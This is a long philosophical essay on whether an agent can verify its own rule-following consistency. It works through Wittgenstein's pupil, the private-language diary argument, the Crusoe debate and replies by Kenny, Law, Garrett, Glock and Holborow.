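# Whether an agent can verify by itself that it is applying its rules consistently

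## What would it mean for an agent to check its own consistency?

An agent that follows a rule can ask whether it is still applying the rule as it did before. An examiner, for example, may wonder whether she marked the last script the same way as the first. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what an agent can learn by asking itself this question. Most of the argument goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and much of it to the book's example of a pupil.

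In *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher trains a pupil who can already write out the natural numbers to write other series on command, so that at the order "+n" he writes 0, n, 2n, 3n and so on. The teacher sets exercises and tests him up to 1000. When told to continue the "+2" series past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil does not see why, because he thought that was how he had to do it. He points to his numbers and answers, in the current translation, "But I did go on in the same way".

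Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may find it natural to understand the order to add 2 as the rest of us would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares the pupil with someone who, when you point at a thing, looks from your fingertip back to your wrist. Going over the old examples will not help, because they all lie below 1000, where the two rules give the same numbers. All 500 steps from 0 to 1000 are correct on either reading. Even if the pupil carefully compares his new steps with his old ones, they will look the same to him.

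Replying that adding 4 isn't the same as adding 2 helps less than one would expect, because the word "same" is unclear until we know what we are comparing. Wittgenstein imagines someone who works out 1, 3, 5, 7 from the formula 2x + 1 and then asks himself whether he is always doing the same thing or something different every time. He could give either answer, since he applies one formula throughout but writes a new number at each step. Wittgenstein remarks that the uses of "rule" and "same" are interwoven. If so, an agent who judges that it went on in the same way has already relied on its grasp of the rule, which is what it wanted to check.

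### Rules, accord and following

A rule here is a general standard that sorts an open-ended range of acts into correct and incorrect. A teacher's order "+2" covers the step from 100034 to 100036, though he did not have that step in mind when he gave it. Wittgenstein allows that the teacher would have answered "1002" if asked at the time what comes after 1000. He likens this to saying that if a man had fallen into the water, I would have jumped in after him. The teacher can reasonably say this, but it does not mean that he had already taken all the steps in his mind. For Wittgenstein, the criterion for how someone means a formula is how we always use it and how our teachers taught us to use it.

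An act accords with a rule when it is what the rule requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2". Continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. The same relation holds between a word and its uses. Someone who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to an American postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. Arguments about number series therefore have consequences for language and thought in general.

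An agent can act in accordance with a rule without following it. Martin Kusch, in *Normativity and Community* (2002), gives the example of the London Underground's escalators, where signs tell passengers to stand on the right and walk on the left. Many tourists cannot read the signs, but most of them stand on the right anyway. To follow a rule, an agent needs at least some awareness of her own act and of what the rule requires. She need not have the rule in mind at every moment (a baseball player who rehearsed the rules while chasing the ball would play badly), but habit alone is not enough. Kusch argues that following a rule cannot be conditioned behaviour, because an agent can deliberately break a rule.

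There is also a difference between an agent thinking it has applied a rule correctly (what seems right) and its having done so (what is right). Wittgenstein writes that to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey it. Kusch quotes a more exact version about the use of signs: something must count as a speaker thinking he is using a sign correctly, something must count as his using it correctly, and he must be able to do the first without the second. This difference exists only if something other than the agent's present impression, called a criterion of correctness, settles whether an application is correct.

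An agent can feel guided without following a rule. Wittgenstein describes a man who runs one point of a pair of compasses along a line while the other point draws. The man keeps changing the opening, with what seems like great precision, and watches the line as if it determined what he did. Nobody watching can find any regularity in his movements or learn his method from them. Wittgenstein says that the line may seem to the man to indicate which way to go, but it is not a rule.

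Applying rules consistently is different from having logically consistent beliefs, which are beliefs that could all be true together. A logician tests for logical consistency by looking for a contradiction. The pupil could pass that test. He believes that the order was "+2" and that 1004 comes after 1000, and these beliefs contradict each other only if he also believes that 1000 + 2 is 1002, which he does not. An examiner whose standards have softened between May and June need not contradict herself either, since her verdicts concern different scripts. Her change is an example of drift, in which an agent changes how it applies a rule without noticing, and she could search her beliefs for contradictions without discovering the change. Conversely, a clerk may apply every clause of a rule book exactly as she did last year and still hold contradictory beliefs because two of the clauses conflict.

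### Whether there is a standard, and whether the agent can tell

Suppose the pupil is alone and asks himself whether 1004 is right. There may be no standard that makes it right or wrong for him. Or there may be a standard that he has failed to meet, and he has no way to find out. These two predicaments are easy to confuse because in both he can say only that 1004 seems right to him.

Being unable to check whether you are right is different, though, from having nothing to be right about. Suppose someone recites a poem from memory after a fire has destroyed the only copy. She has the third line either right or wrong, even if she will never know which. If a second copy turned up, she could check against it. A child who makes up a tune as he goes along cannot get the third bar wrong, however good or bad his memory is, because nothing fixed what the third bar was to be. He has nothing to compare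 the tune with, so any "check" he made would pass, and passing would not show that he had it right.

Some philosophers hold that we can't speak of correctness where correction is impossible. The poem is not much of a problem for this view, since anyone could once have compared the recital with the written text.

In much of the literature, it matters which of the two an argument is about. Wittgenstein's best-known example after the pupil is a speaker who keeps a diary of a sensation that only he can know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the diarist has not shown that there was anything determinate to remember. This difficulty comes before the one that commentators long saw in the example, which is how the diarist can be sure that he has recalled the sensation correctly, because even a bad memory is a memory of something.

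Saul Kripke's sceptic also challenges the standard, by asking what fact about a speaker settles which rule he has been following. The sceptic grants the speaker a faultless memory and access to every relevant fact about his own mind and behaviour, and concludes that if he still cannot produce the fact, it does not exist. On the usual reading, then, the challenge concerns whether there is such a fact, rather than whether the speaker can know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Hannah Ginsborg's defence of a reading on which the challenge does concern knowledge.

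The dispute over whether a person isolated from birth could follow rules covers both questions, because she would need a standard and a way to catch her own mistakes. Studies of people whose standards shift, or of language models that assess their own answers, usually assume a standard and test only whether the agent can tell when it has failed to meet that standard.

### Checking alone and checking with others

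An agent that checks itself can repeat the step, consult its memory, look at a written record or use an instrument. The pupil could try all of these. If he repeats the step, he gets 1004 again. Even if he remembers every example the teacher gave him, they all fit what he has just done. His exercise book preserves the same examples more reliably, but they stop at 1000.

A calculator is a more promising check. If he keys in 1000 + 2, it shows 1002 whatever he expected, and this might well make him doubt himself. But he might instead decide that past 1000 the order "+2" calls for keying in 4. Although the reading doesn't depend on his impression of the rule, his view of how the reading relates to the order still does.

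Wittgenstein gives an example for each end of this range. A man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true learns nothing from the second copy that he couldn't learn from the first. A man who judges from a sensation that his blood pressure is rising can look at a manometer, a pressure gauge, and find that he was wrong. The manometer is a real check, but only on his blood pressure, which other people can measure too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether the sensation itself was "really the same" as last time is irrelevant.

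An outside check uses the judgement of someone or something other than the agent, such as the teacher or a second examiner. Michael Esfeld, whom Kusch quotes with approval, argues that this does more than add another opinion to those the agent held on Monday and Tuesday. Two people can disagree at the same moment about how to continue a series, and can then press each other until they converge. A past self cannot answer back, so the agent's present inclination always prevails. This seems right about memory alone. It is less clearly right about records, because an agent can be surprised by the list she wrote yesterday, though she alone decides what the surprise means.

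An outside check is not guaranteed to be right either. Wittgenstein's pupil is unmoved by the teacher's protest, and when Wittgenstein imagines two people who react differently to the same order and training, he asks which of them is right. A second judge can show an agent that their judgements differ, but the agent needs a further argument to establish that it should believe the second judge.

### Private languages, solitary speakers and two Crusoes

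Much of the debate concerns imagined languages and speakers, and confusing them quickly leads to mistakes. A private language, in Wittgenstein's sense, is one whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. A diary in a secret code does not qualify, because somebody could break the code. Just before he introduces the idea, Wittgenstein describes people who speak only to themselves, as they go about their activities. Their language is not private either, because an explorer who watched and listened might manage to translate it, and could then predict what they would do.

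Kusch follows a common usage in calling a language "solitary" when others could share it but nobody does. Similarly, a solitary rule-follower is an agent whose rules nobody else in fact shares or checks. An argument that rules out private languages needs a further premise to rule out solitary ones.

Isolation can also be physical or social. A person who spends an afternoon by herself is physically isolated, but not socially isolated, because she still anticipates blame and reward and makes plans that involve other people. A child raised by wolves would be isolated in both ways. Defoe's Robinson Crusoe grew up among people and then spent twenty-six years alone, and Kusch reports that intuitions diverge over whether he was socially isolated or just had a very long interval between meetings with other people.

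Before he reached the island, Crusoe had learned a language and other people had corrected him for years. The encyclopedia entry *Private Language Problem* formulates the thesis that a man who has always lived in isolation could not possess a language. Even that thesis is consistent with Crusoe still having the language he learned earlier. The test case is therefore the lifelong Crusoe, an imagined human being isolated from others since birth.

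On the community view, following a rule requires some relation to other rule-followers, so it is hard to see how a solitary Crusoe could follow one. Individualists, who reject this view, see no reason why he couldn't. Both sides agree that an agent who existed for only a moment could not follow a rule, and Wittgenstein himself denies that there could have been only one occasion on which someone obeyed a rule. The two sides disagree about whether rule-following requires several people or whether one person at different times is enough.

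The dispute began soon after the *Investigations* appeared in 1953, two years after Wittgenstein's death. In 1954 the Aristotelian Society published a symposium in which A. J. Ayer (1954), in *Can there be a private language?*, argued that a Crusoe alone since infancy could invent a language for himself, and Rush Rhees (1954), in a reply under the same title, denied it. Rhees held, as J. S. Clegg reports, that a word has a significant use only if a speaker can use it both rightly and wrongly, and that someone for whom this difference has gone says nothing. For almost thirty years afterwards, commentators argued largely about memory and whether a private speaker could check it. Then Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), made the paradox about rules central and treated the impossibility of a private language as a corollary. Many specialists think he misread Wittgenstein,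 but his version has set the terms of most of the discussion since, and it revived the dispute over Crusoe.

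## Why can Wittgenstein's diarist not tell seeming the same from being the same?

In §202 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein distinguishes following a rule from thinking one is following it. He concludes that nobody can follow a rule "privately", because then the two would be the same. He does not explain there what a private rule would be. His main example, the diary of a sensation, comes some fifty sections later.

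Sensations seem the best place to look for private rules, because each of us seems to know what an itch is just by having one. Naming the itch would then seem enough to settle how to use the name from then on. Marie McGinn, in her guidebook to the *Investigations*, finds a version of this thought in the psychologist William James, whose work Wittgenstein knew well. James complained that we name many sensations after the objects that usually cause them, as when we speak of a cheesy taste. He wanted a special vocabulary for subjective facts that did not depend on outward things. Only the speaker of such a language could judge whether he was using it consistently, and Wittgenstein asks whether there would be anything for him to judge.

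### The diary

Wittgenstein's target is a private language, so he has to imagine someone who has sensations but no natural way of showing them, and who simply attaches names to them (§256). Our ordinary words for sensations are not private in this way. Other people can understand a migraine sufferer's headache diary because we connect the word "headache" with wincing, complaining and lying down in the dark.

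In §258 the diarist wants to record each time a certain sensation recurs. He associates it with the sign "S" and writes "S" in a calendar on every day he has it. He can't define "S" in words, since anyone who understood the words could then understand "S". He can try to give himself an ostensive definition, which works by pointing to a sample, as when someone points at a pencil and says "This is a pencil". He can't point a finger at the sensation, but he can concentrate on it while writing "S", and so point to it inwardly.

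Wittgenstein asks what this ceremony is for, since a definition should fix the meaning of a sign. The diarist replies that concentrating does this by committing the connection between sign and sensation to memory. According to Wittgenstein, that can only mean that the diarist will remember the connection correctly in the future, but the diarist has "no criterion of correctness". One would like to say that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct". But Wittgenstein concludes that we then can't talk about "correct" here.

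Stephen Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, contrasts the diarist with someone who points at a piece of coloured card and decides to call its colour "puce". She can keep the card in a drawer and, if she later sees something that looks puce, take out the card and compare the two. The card's colour doesn't depend on what she thinks it is. The diarist has only today's sensation and an impression that it is S again.

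In *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, Garrett sets out §258 as a short argument: any language needs a distinction between what is right and what seems right, a private language can't have one, and so there can't be a private language. But Garrett points out that Wittgenstein's remarks support a weaker claim than the second premise, that the diarist can't tell the two apart. Like the woman who recites the burned poem, he might be right or wrong without ever knowing which. One reading of §258 closes the gap with the claim that there is no rule where no check is possible, which needs separate discussion. The other readings are attempts to reach Wittgenstein's conclusion without that claim.

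### What could the diarist mean by "S"?

Suppose a week after the ceremony the diarist has another sensation and thinks "This is S again". We can ask what he means by "S", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two possible answers in Wittgenstein's discussion.

If the diarist says that by "S" he means the sensation he has now, he can't be wrong, but he hasn't made a claim either. "This is S" can be true or false only if its meaning comes from something other than what determines whether it is true. If today's sensation does both, he has at best defined "S" again. Thirty such entries would show him that he wrote "S" on thirty days, but not whether he felt the same sensation on any two of them. Anthony Kenny, in *Wittgenstein*, compares the sentence to a yardstick that grows or shrinks to the length of whatever we want to measure. Wittgenstein gives a similar example in §279, of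 a man who insists that he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it.

Or the diarist may say that by "S" he means the sensation he named last week. Today's sensation could then fail to match last week's, but last week's is gone, so he has to compare today's with a memory of it. Kenny asks whether the wrong memory could come up instead. If it couldn't, "S" means whatever memory comes up, and again whatever seems right is right. If it could, Kenny argues, the diarist doesn't really know what he means by "S". He also can't fall back on saying that he at least believes this is S. Wittgenstein's reply to that is "Perhaps you believe that you believe it!" (§260). The diarist can't believe that this is S, truly or falsely, without knowing what "S" means.

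The second half of Kenny's dilemma seems hasty, because people know plenty of things that they might have misremembered. I may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, even though "Sydney" could have come to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this objection, on the ground that knowing something requires only that one is not in fact wrong about it. So if the diarist did name a sensation last week, which is a separate question, and the right memory comes to him today, it is hard to see why he doesn't know what he means.

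### The timetable and the morning paper

Wittgenstein discusses the appeal to memory in §265. He asks us to imagine a table, something like a dictionary, that exists only in our minds. A real dictionary can justify translating one word by another, and he asks whether looking a word up in the imagined one could justify it too. An opponent in the dialogue replies that this would be a subjective justification. Wittgenstein answers that justifying something means appealing to something independent.

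An opponent can fairly reply that one memory can check another, but Wittgenstein says this works only if the second memory can itself be tested for correctness. If I am not sure that I have remembered when my train leaves, I can try to picture the page of the timetable. This often works, because there is a printed timetable that my picture may or may not match. Wittgenstein compares relying on a picture that nobody could test to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

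Kenny explains that the diarist's mental table would list signs beside remembered samples, and that to use it he must call up the sample that belongs beside "S" and not the one beside "T". He could find the right sample in a printed table by running his finger along the row, but in an imagined table he can only remember which sample goes with "S". He is then relying on the same memory he wanted the table to confirm. This is why Wittgenstein compares him to someone who checks a newspaper report against other copies of the same paper. Kenny contrasts this with checking two different newspapers owned by the same untrustworthy magnate, which would be poor evidence but might at least disagree.

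An independent check must therefore be able to show that the person making it is wrong, and looking at a real object does not guarantee this. In §266 Wittgenstein describes someone who looks at a clock to find out the time, and someone who moves the hands of a clock until their position strikes him as right. Only the first could learn from the clock that he was wrong about the time. In §267 Wittgenstein imagines a man who tries to justify the dimensions of an imaginary bridge by imagining loading tests on the material. The man has only imagined justifying his choice, because he can imagine the bridge passing any test.

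An examiner who is unsure about a mark can make the same mistake by asking herself again whether the script feels like a B. This only repeats her first impression, just as a second copy of the same newspaper only repeats what the first one said. Unlike the diarist, she has a written mark scheme, but she has to read it to check her mark independently.

### The manometer

Wittgenstein says in §260 that a note has a function and that "S" so far has none. In §270 he gives "S" a function. The diarist discovers that whenever he has a particular sensation, a manometer shows that his blood pressure is rising. He can now report a rise without the instrument, which is useful.

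Wittgenstein concludes that if the diarist's announcements keep proving correct, it makes no difference whether he has recognised the sensation correctly. We can suppose that he regularly misidentifies it, and his announcements will be just as accurate. Wittgenstein compares the supposed mistake to a knob that looks as if it adjusts a machine but is only an ornament. On his view, then, a defender of private language cannot treat the correct announcements as the missing confirmation that the diarist has been recognising the same sensation each time.

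According to Kenny, we expect misidentifying the sensation to spoil the diarist's prediction because we picture two steps. The diarist identifies his sensation as one of kind S, and then he remembers that sensations of kind S go with rising blood pressure. Suppose he gets both steps wrong, taking a T for an S and misremembering which kind goes with the rise. The errors cancel and his prediction is true. If the prediction is false, he has no reason to blame the identification rather than the memory. He would have a reason only if "identifying the sensation" meant identifying it as the one that goes with rising blood pressure. But then there is only one step, and "S" is a word that anyone could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia goes a little further and says that, for all Wittgenstein has told us about its use, "S" might just mean that the diarist's blood pressure is rising.

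In §271 Wittgenstein applies the same thought to a public word. He imagines a person who can't remember what "pain" means and constantly calls different things by that name, yet uses the word exactly as the rest of us do. The supposed changes make no difference, and he likens them to a wheel that turns without moving the rest of the mechanism.

So the manometer, unlike the imagined table, can show the diarist that he is wrong, but only about his blood pressure. Agents without a private language face a milder version of this problem. A doctor may have diagnosed the same disease correctly for twenty years while gradually changing which symptoms she goes by. Her record shows that her diagnoses are good, but not that she has made them in the same way. Which symptoms she used is a further fact, and a colleague could find it in her notes. Wittgenstein claims that there is no such further fact for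 the diarist to find.

### Is the trouble with the diarist's memory?

Philosophers disagree about how the argument is meant to work. An earlier paper by Law, *Five Private Language Arguments* (2007), identifies five main interpretations, only some of which depend on verificationism. Verificationism is the view that a statement has meaning only if somebody could in principle find out whether it is true.

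Most early commentators read the argument as raising a doubt about memory. They took "remembering the connection correctly" to mean writing "S" when, and only when, one really has S. In the debate that followed, as Kenny describes it, critics objected that our memory for public objects is no more trustworthy than our memory for private sensations, so the argument would rule out public languages as well. Defenders replied that people can correct mistakes about public objects but not about private sensations, and that we can't speak of correctness where correction is impossible. The critics then either denied that truth depends on the possibility of correction or tried to show that the diarist could check himself.

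Wittgenstein says that we can't talk about "correct" in the diarist's case. Some readers might take the diarist's self-check to fail for lack of evidence, which is an intelligible problem but doesn't seem to be Wittgenstein's. On that reading there is a standard, since today's sensation either is or isn't the kind that the diarist named, but nobody can corroborate his judgment. A better memory would make him more likely to be right, though he still couldn't prove that he was.

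Kenny thinks both sides misunderstood what the diarist has to remember. A person who knows what "woman" means may still mistake a woman for a man in bad light, so giving "S" a meaning can't require the diarist never to misapply it. But he must remember which sensation the sign stands for. The question is then how he will know next week what he means by "S", rather than how he will know that something is S.

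Kenny uses this to defend Wittgenstein against the charge of verificationism. Elsewhere in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein advises us to assume that the private object constantly changes, and that we don't notice because our memory constantly deceives us. Kenny takes the question behind this advice to be "What possible difference would it make?", though it is natural to take it to be "How would you ever find out?"

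If Kenny is right, an agent can't confirm that it has kept a meaning by consulting its memory of that meaning, however often it does so. It needs something outside that memory, such as a dictionary or a sample. This seems correct, but it leaves Kenny open to the objection about Canberra. A speaker with a good memory may know what he means without being able to confirm it, so Kenny's diarist might be using "S" correctly.

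The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects an assumption shared by Kenny and the commentators he criticises, that the diarist attached "S" to a sensation at the ceremony and now only has to remember the connection. Whether he made that connection is the point in dispute, and remembering can't create it if he didn't make it.

This is hard to appreciate because we tend to help the diarist without noticing. When we picture S as a dull ache behind the left eye, and so find it obvious that he either has it again or doesn't, we are using a word we learned from other people. "Ache" comes with a way of telling aches from itches and one ache from another, so describing S with it gives the diarist a standard that he was meant to create for himself. Wittgenstein says in §261 that we have no right even to call S a sensation, since "sensation" is a word of our common language. We can't retreat to saying that the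 diarist has *something*, either, because, as Munz (2024) says in *Discussions of a Private Language*, if "something" means anything here, it has a public meaning.

On the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation, Wittgenstein tells the diary story from inside, in words such as "attend" and "remember", to see whether it can be made to work, not to describe a strange but possible case. Some philosophers conclude that he isn't offering a proof. Norman Malcolm took him to be assuming a private language and deducing that it would not be a language, but Barry Stroud, as Munz reports, denies that Wittgenstein meant to prove any such thing. The diarist ends up without a rule on either reading, so the disagreement matters less here than it might seem.

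On this interpretation, the diarist's self-check fails because he has nothing to check. This reading best fits Wittgenstein's refusal to talk about "correct", and it is fairly narrow, since it applies only to signs whose sole definition is an inward ceremony. A person alone on an island who names the trees can be right or wrong about something independent of her impressions, which is why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the argument doesn't exclude even a lifelong Crusoe. The diarist may still protest that he concentrated on *this*, and that this was definite enough, so we need a reason to think that concentrating isn't sufficient.

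### Stage-setting

One reason comes from §257, just before the diary, where Wittgenstein says that much must be ready in the language before mere naming makes sense. In the older translation, naming presupposes a great deal of "stage-setting". Law illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of someone who points at a pencil and says "tove". The word could mean pencil, that particular pencil, yellow, wooden object, object that weighs less than 500 grams, or object in the Northern Hemisphere. Pointing alone doesn't show which is meant. It narrows the meaning much further if the listener already knows that "tove" is the name of a colour, although he still has to learn whether it covers all yellows or only lemon yellow.

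Until somebody settles this, nothing determines whether a yellow crayon is another tove. Law credits McGinn with reading §258 this way. When the diarist points inwardly, he leaves just as much unsettled as the man with the pencil does. He can't settle it by adding that "S" names a kind of sensation, because he is trying to start a language from nothing, and the category of sensations comes from the language he already shares with others.

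Law objects that this shows, at best, that a language can't begin with a bare act of pointing. Public language can't have begun that way either, with someone pointing to a rock and making a sound that the others accepted as its name. It must have begun some other way, and Law asks why a private language couldn't begin that way too.

Kenny considers a defender who proposes some private counterpart to training in the use of words. He replies that the private case can't have the background such training needs. His reply needs an account of that background, and McGinn's description of how a child learns the word "pain" helps to supply one. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences. They don't tell him to look inwards. The new words replace the crying, so they have a place in his life before he can define anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that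 public language depends on people reacting alike. Most children will look where somebody points, whereas cats respond in all sorts of ways.

We don't know how public language began, but it plausibly grew out of such reactions. The diarist can't start from them because, by hypothesis, he has no natural expression of S for the sign to replace. Wittgenstein makes a related point in §268 about a man whose right hand gives his left hand money. The right hand can write a deed of gift and the left hand a receipt, but the consequences of a real gift don't follow. We can likewise still ask "Well, and now what?" after the diarist has gone through the motions of a definition.

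This answers Law's question about how public language probably started. It doesn't prove that no private way exists, and Garrett describes what may be the best candidate, which he takes from Crispin Wright. The diarist could become a theorist, naming many sensations instead of one and looking for regularities among them. Suppose he finds that S1, S2 and S3 always occur in that order. If he later recognises an S3, he may realise that he misclassified an earlier sensation as S1. Garrett concludes that the diarist can construct a working distinction between being right and seeming right, and that Wittgenstein had too simple a view of the diarist's resources.

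The theorist is better off than the man with the newspapers. If he has recorded S1, S2, S3 fifty times and then records S4, S2, S3, his entries conflict with his theory. He might correct "S4" to "S1", allow an exception to the regularity, or decide that he has been using "S2" for two different sensations. So he can be surprised, and his signs have a function without any manometer. But his evidence for the regularity includes fifty entries of "S1", which count as evidence only if he used that sign in the same way each time. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, he still has to explain what that way was. He may answer that public science can't check all of its observations at once either, which is close to an objection of Ayer's about public language. I don't think Wright's theorist refutes the argument, but he makes it much harder to claim that a private diarist could never find fault with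 his own entries.

On the stage-setting reading, an agent can ask whether it has gone on in the same way only within a practice that fixes what counts as the same. This does not by itself require other people to take part. If a suitable practice could develop within one person's life, she could use it to check her own consistency.

### Circularity

Wittgenstein's remark about colour words in §239 gives another reason to doubt that concentrating is enough. He asks how someone is to know which colour to pick out when he hears "red". If we answer that he should take the colour whose image occurs to him, we then have to ask how he knows which colour that is. Law gives the example of picking a red flower from a bunch. If I need a mental sample to find the red flower, I need a further sample to find the first one, and so on without end. If at some point I can recognise red without a sample, I might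 as well do so with the flower.

Law quotes Peter Hacker applying this to the diarist. To call up the memory of S and not some other sensation, the diarist must already know what "S" means, but his knowledge was supposed to consist in calling up that memory. A card marked "S" in a drawer wouldn't raise the problem, because he could find it by its label. Kenny's account of the mental table is very similar, though his complaint is that the diarist's check can't confirm anything, while Hacker's is that the diarist's account of what he knows presupposes that knowledge.

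Law objects that Hacker requires the diarist to make an unnecessary comparison. Wittgenstein thinks we can pick out a red flower without comparing it to anything. If so, the diarist may be able to recognise S in the same way. This is the better of Law's two objections because it relies on something Wittgenstein accepts.

The best reply is that the diarist needed his sample for more than recognition. Someone who picks red flowers without a sample can still get it wrong, because the word "red" has an established use. Other people taught it to her, they will object if she comes back with a yellow flower, and she can hold the flower against a colour chart. Whether her choice is right doesn't depend on how she made it. The diarist had only the original sensation to make a later entry right or wrong. If he now says that he just recognises S, without appealing to that sensation, he needs to explain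 what would make his recognition mistaken.

Law holds that a user of a sign needs only to be reliable in applying it as he first intended, so he would probably say that a diarist who departs from his original intention is mistaken. But this assumes that the original intention picked out something definite. Wittgenstein anticipates this reply in §263, where someone insists that he can inwardly resolve to call this "pain" in the future, and Wittgenstein asks whether he is sure that concentrating on his feeling was enough for that. Law's diarist also cannot show that he is reliable by producing brain scans with the same pattern on every day marked "S", because the scanner would then take the place of the manometer, and other people could learn to use "S" from the scans.

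Even if Law is right and the diarist can recognise S directly, he still has no way to test that ability. Testing it from memory would be circular in the way Hacker describes. An examiner who recalls a typical B and compares a script with it relies on her present idea of a B both to recall the example and to judge the script. She may well be marking correctly, but the comparison would reassure her just as much if her idea of a B had changed since May.

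## Can there be a rule that its follower has no way to check?

Many of Wittgenstein's defenders argue that if neither the diarist nor anyone else could ever check an entry, there is nothing for him to get right. Law calls this the "No Check, No Rule" argument. It supplies the step that Garrett found missing in §258, from the claim that the diarist can't tell whether an entry is right to the claim that no entry is right or wrong. If the argument works, no agent could follow a rule that it had no possible way of checking.

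### The principle

Law takes the principle from Hans-Johann Glock, who holds that rules are standards of correctness and that "there is no such thing as a non-operational standard of correctness". A non-operational standard would be one that nobody could use, even in principle, to tell correct applications from incorrect ones. Law's card for "puce" is an operational standard, and other people who know the word can serve as one too. Applied to the diary, the argument runs as follows:

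1. A rule is a standard that sorts its applications into correct and incorrect.
2. Nothing is such a standard unless someone could, at least in principle, use it to tell the correct applications from the incorrect ones.
3. Nobody, including the diarist, could use his supposed rule for "S" in this way.
4. So the diarist has no rule for "S", and his entries are neither correct nor incorrect.

The first premise only says what a rule is. Law doubts the third because the diarist could test his memory in general. He could memorise pairs of letters and colours from a printed card, write them down without looking, and compare his list with the card. A good score would give him some reason to trust his memory of S as well. But a good memory helps him with "S" only if he had already connected the sign with a kind of sensation, and the test with the card can't show whether he did.

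Most of the dispute concerns the second premise.

### The prisoner's diary

Law offers a counterexample. A prisoner keeps a diary and puts an exclamation mark in the top right-hand corner of the page on each day he sees a rat in his cell. He doesn't write down what the mark means or tell his jailers. After a year he has marked about half the pages, and he begins to doubt whether the marks stand for days with a rat or days without one. Counting them won't help, since either meaning would give about the same number. He has only his memory, and there may be nothing that he or anyone else could use to confirm it.

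Law thinks the prisoner has clearly been following a rule anyway. If he now marked a page on a day without a rat, he would be making a mistake. Law concludes that Glock's principle is false.

Law seems right about the prisoner, but the case may not affect Glock's principle, which concerns what someone could use *in principle*. Other people can see rats, so a guard at the spyhole could have listed the days on which one appeared. Anyone who compared his list with the diary would soon have worked out what the mark meant and which entries were wrong. The prisoner's standard is usable, although nobody used it, so his mark isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense.

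The prisoner can see whether there is a rat in his cell today, but he can't find out by looking whether marking rat days is what he set out to do a year ago. His case therefore shows that someone can be well placed to apply a rule but badly placed to confirm that it is the rule he started with. Even if this is no problem for Glock, it is a problem for anyone who wants to verify his own consistency.

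Law expects his opponents to say that a check need only have been possible. He replies that this is gerrymandering. If someone can follow a rule without an actual check, he sees no reason to require a possible one, except to count the prisoner as following a rule but not the diarist.

The accusation of gerrymandering seems unfair, because Glock's own wording already includes "in principle", and others had weakened the requirement long before Law described his prisoner. *The Private Language Argument* (Coelho, 2009) reports that L. C. Holborow, in an article in a 1971 collection, held that a check must be possible but need not be made in every case. But Law is right to ask for an independent reason to accept the weaker principle. Garrett makes a similar complaint, using the example of a castaway who names the trees on his island. Garrett says that if the castaway speaks a language, this is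 because of facts about him and his world, not because we might arrive and correct him.

One possible reason is that a check is usually possible only where there is something independent to check. The guard could have caught the prisoner's mistakes because the rats came and went whatever the prisoner wrote or remembered. Given what the prisoner had resolved to record, whether his entries were right depended on the rats, and it would have even if the guard had no spyhole. On this view, being checkable is a sign of a standard but doesn't create one. A defender of private language can then say that S also comes and goes whatever the diarist writes. Whether this helps depends on whether the diarist ever settled which sensations count as S, which is a different question from whether anyone could check.

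### A headache that nobody else could check

Holborow also describes a case that tests the second premise more directly than the prisoner does. In what he calls a partially private language, the speaker describes the general character of a sensation in the ordinary way but also distinguishes a specific type that she can't convey to anyone. For example, a woman might get headaches and tell people about them as we all do. One kind strikes her as unlike the rest, but she doesn't behave any differently when she has it, and no words describe the difference. She calls it "the odd one". Nobody could check, even in principle, whether this morning's headache is the odd one again.

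Holborow concludes that the woman can claim to tell the two kinds apart, at least if the difference is striking enough. Holborow accepts that the woman must specify what she claims to recognise, but Coelho thinks she could do so only in language, which the case rules out. He would allow her to describe it in words for other experiences, but then other people could understand the description and ask her about it, and the headache would no longer be a counterexample.

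Holborow's case seems to me a more serious difficulty for Glock than Law's. The woman already knows what a headache is and what it is for two headaches to differ, so she has much of the background that the diarist lacks. It is hard to believe that she couldn't be wrong in thinking that she had the odd one again. But I doubt that her case is uncheckable. Headaches have causes, they last for different lengths of time, and some respond to aspirin. If the odd one never differed from the others in any such way, we might wonder what she was noticing.

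### Is the principle verificationist?

The second premise looks like verificationism, a charge Judith Jarvis Thomson made in *Private Languages* (1964). She was criticizing Norman Malcolm's version of the argument, which she thought critics should not credit to Wittgenstein at all. As Coelho reconstructs the charge, the argument assumes that someone who follows a rule must be able to break it unwittingly, and then claims that nobody can do this unless it is logically possible for another person to find out. Thomson thought this second claim only restated a discredited doctrine.

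She also doubted that words have rules in the required sense. If the rule for "table" is to call this, and other similar things, "table", she asked whether it obliges us to shout the word whenever we see one. Coelho replies that Wittgenstein's rules are customs that people learn through training, not orders, and that mistakes in a custom are normally unwitting. A pianist who deliberately presses the wrong keys, for example, hasn't made a mistake. This deals with her doubt about rules, but not with her claim that the argument is verificationist.

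A common defence of the principle is that it applies only to rules. Law distinguishes a strong version of the argument, which requires every meaningful statement to be verifiable, from a weak version, which requires this only of a rule-follower's applications of a rule. Someone who accepts the weak version can still believe there are facts about galaxies too distant for any signal to reach us. Law replies that the weaker principle still needs an argument, and that the example of the prisoner makes even this principle implausible.

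Garrett tries to supply the argument. He concedes that the step from "the diarist can't make out the distinction" to "there is no distinction" may deserve to be called verificationist, but he says that verificationism about meaning is much less controversial than verificationism about truth. There may well be truths about the world that nobody can ever discover, but he thinks it would be bizarre if a language contained distinctions of meaning that its own speakers necessarily couldn't make out. This is plausible, because meanings are supposed to be things speakers use. But it only counts against distinctions that speakers necessarily can't make out, and the prisoner's meaning is not *necessarily* beyond his reach, even if he can't now confirm that he has kept to it.

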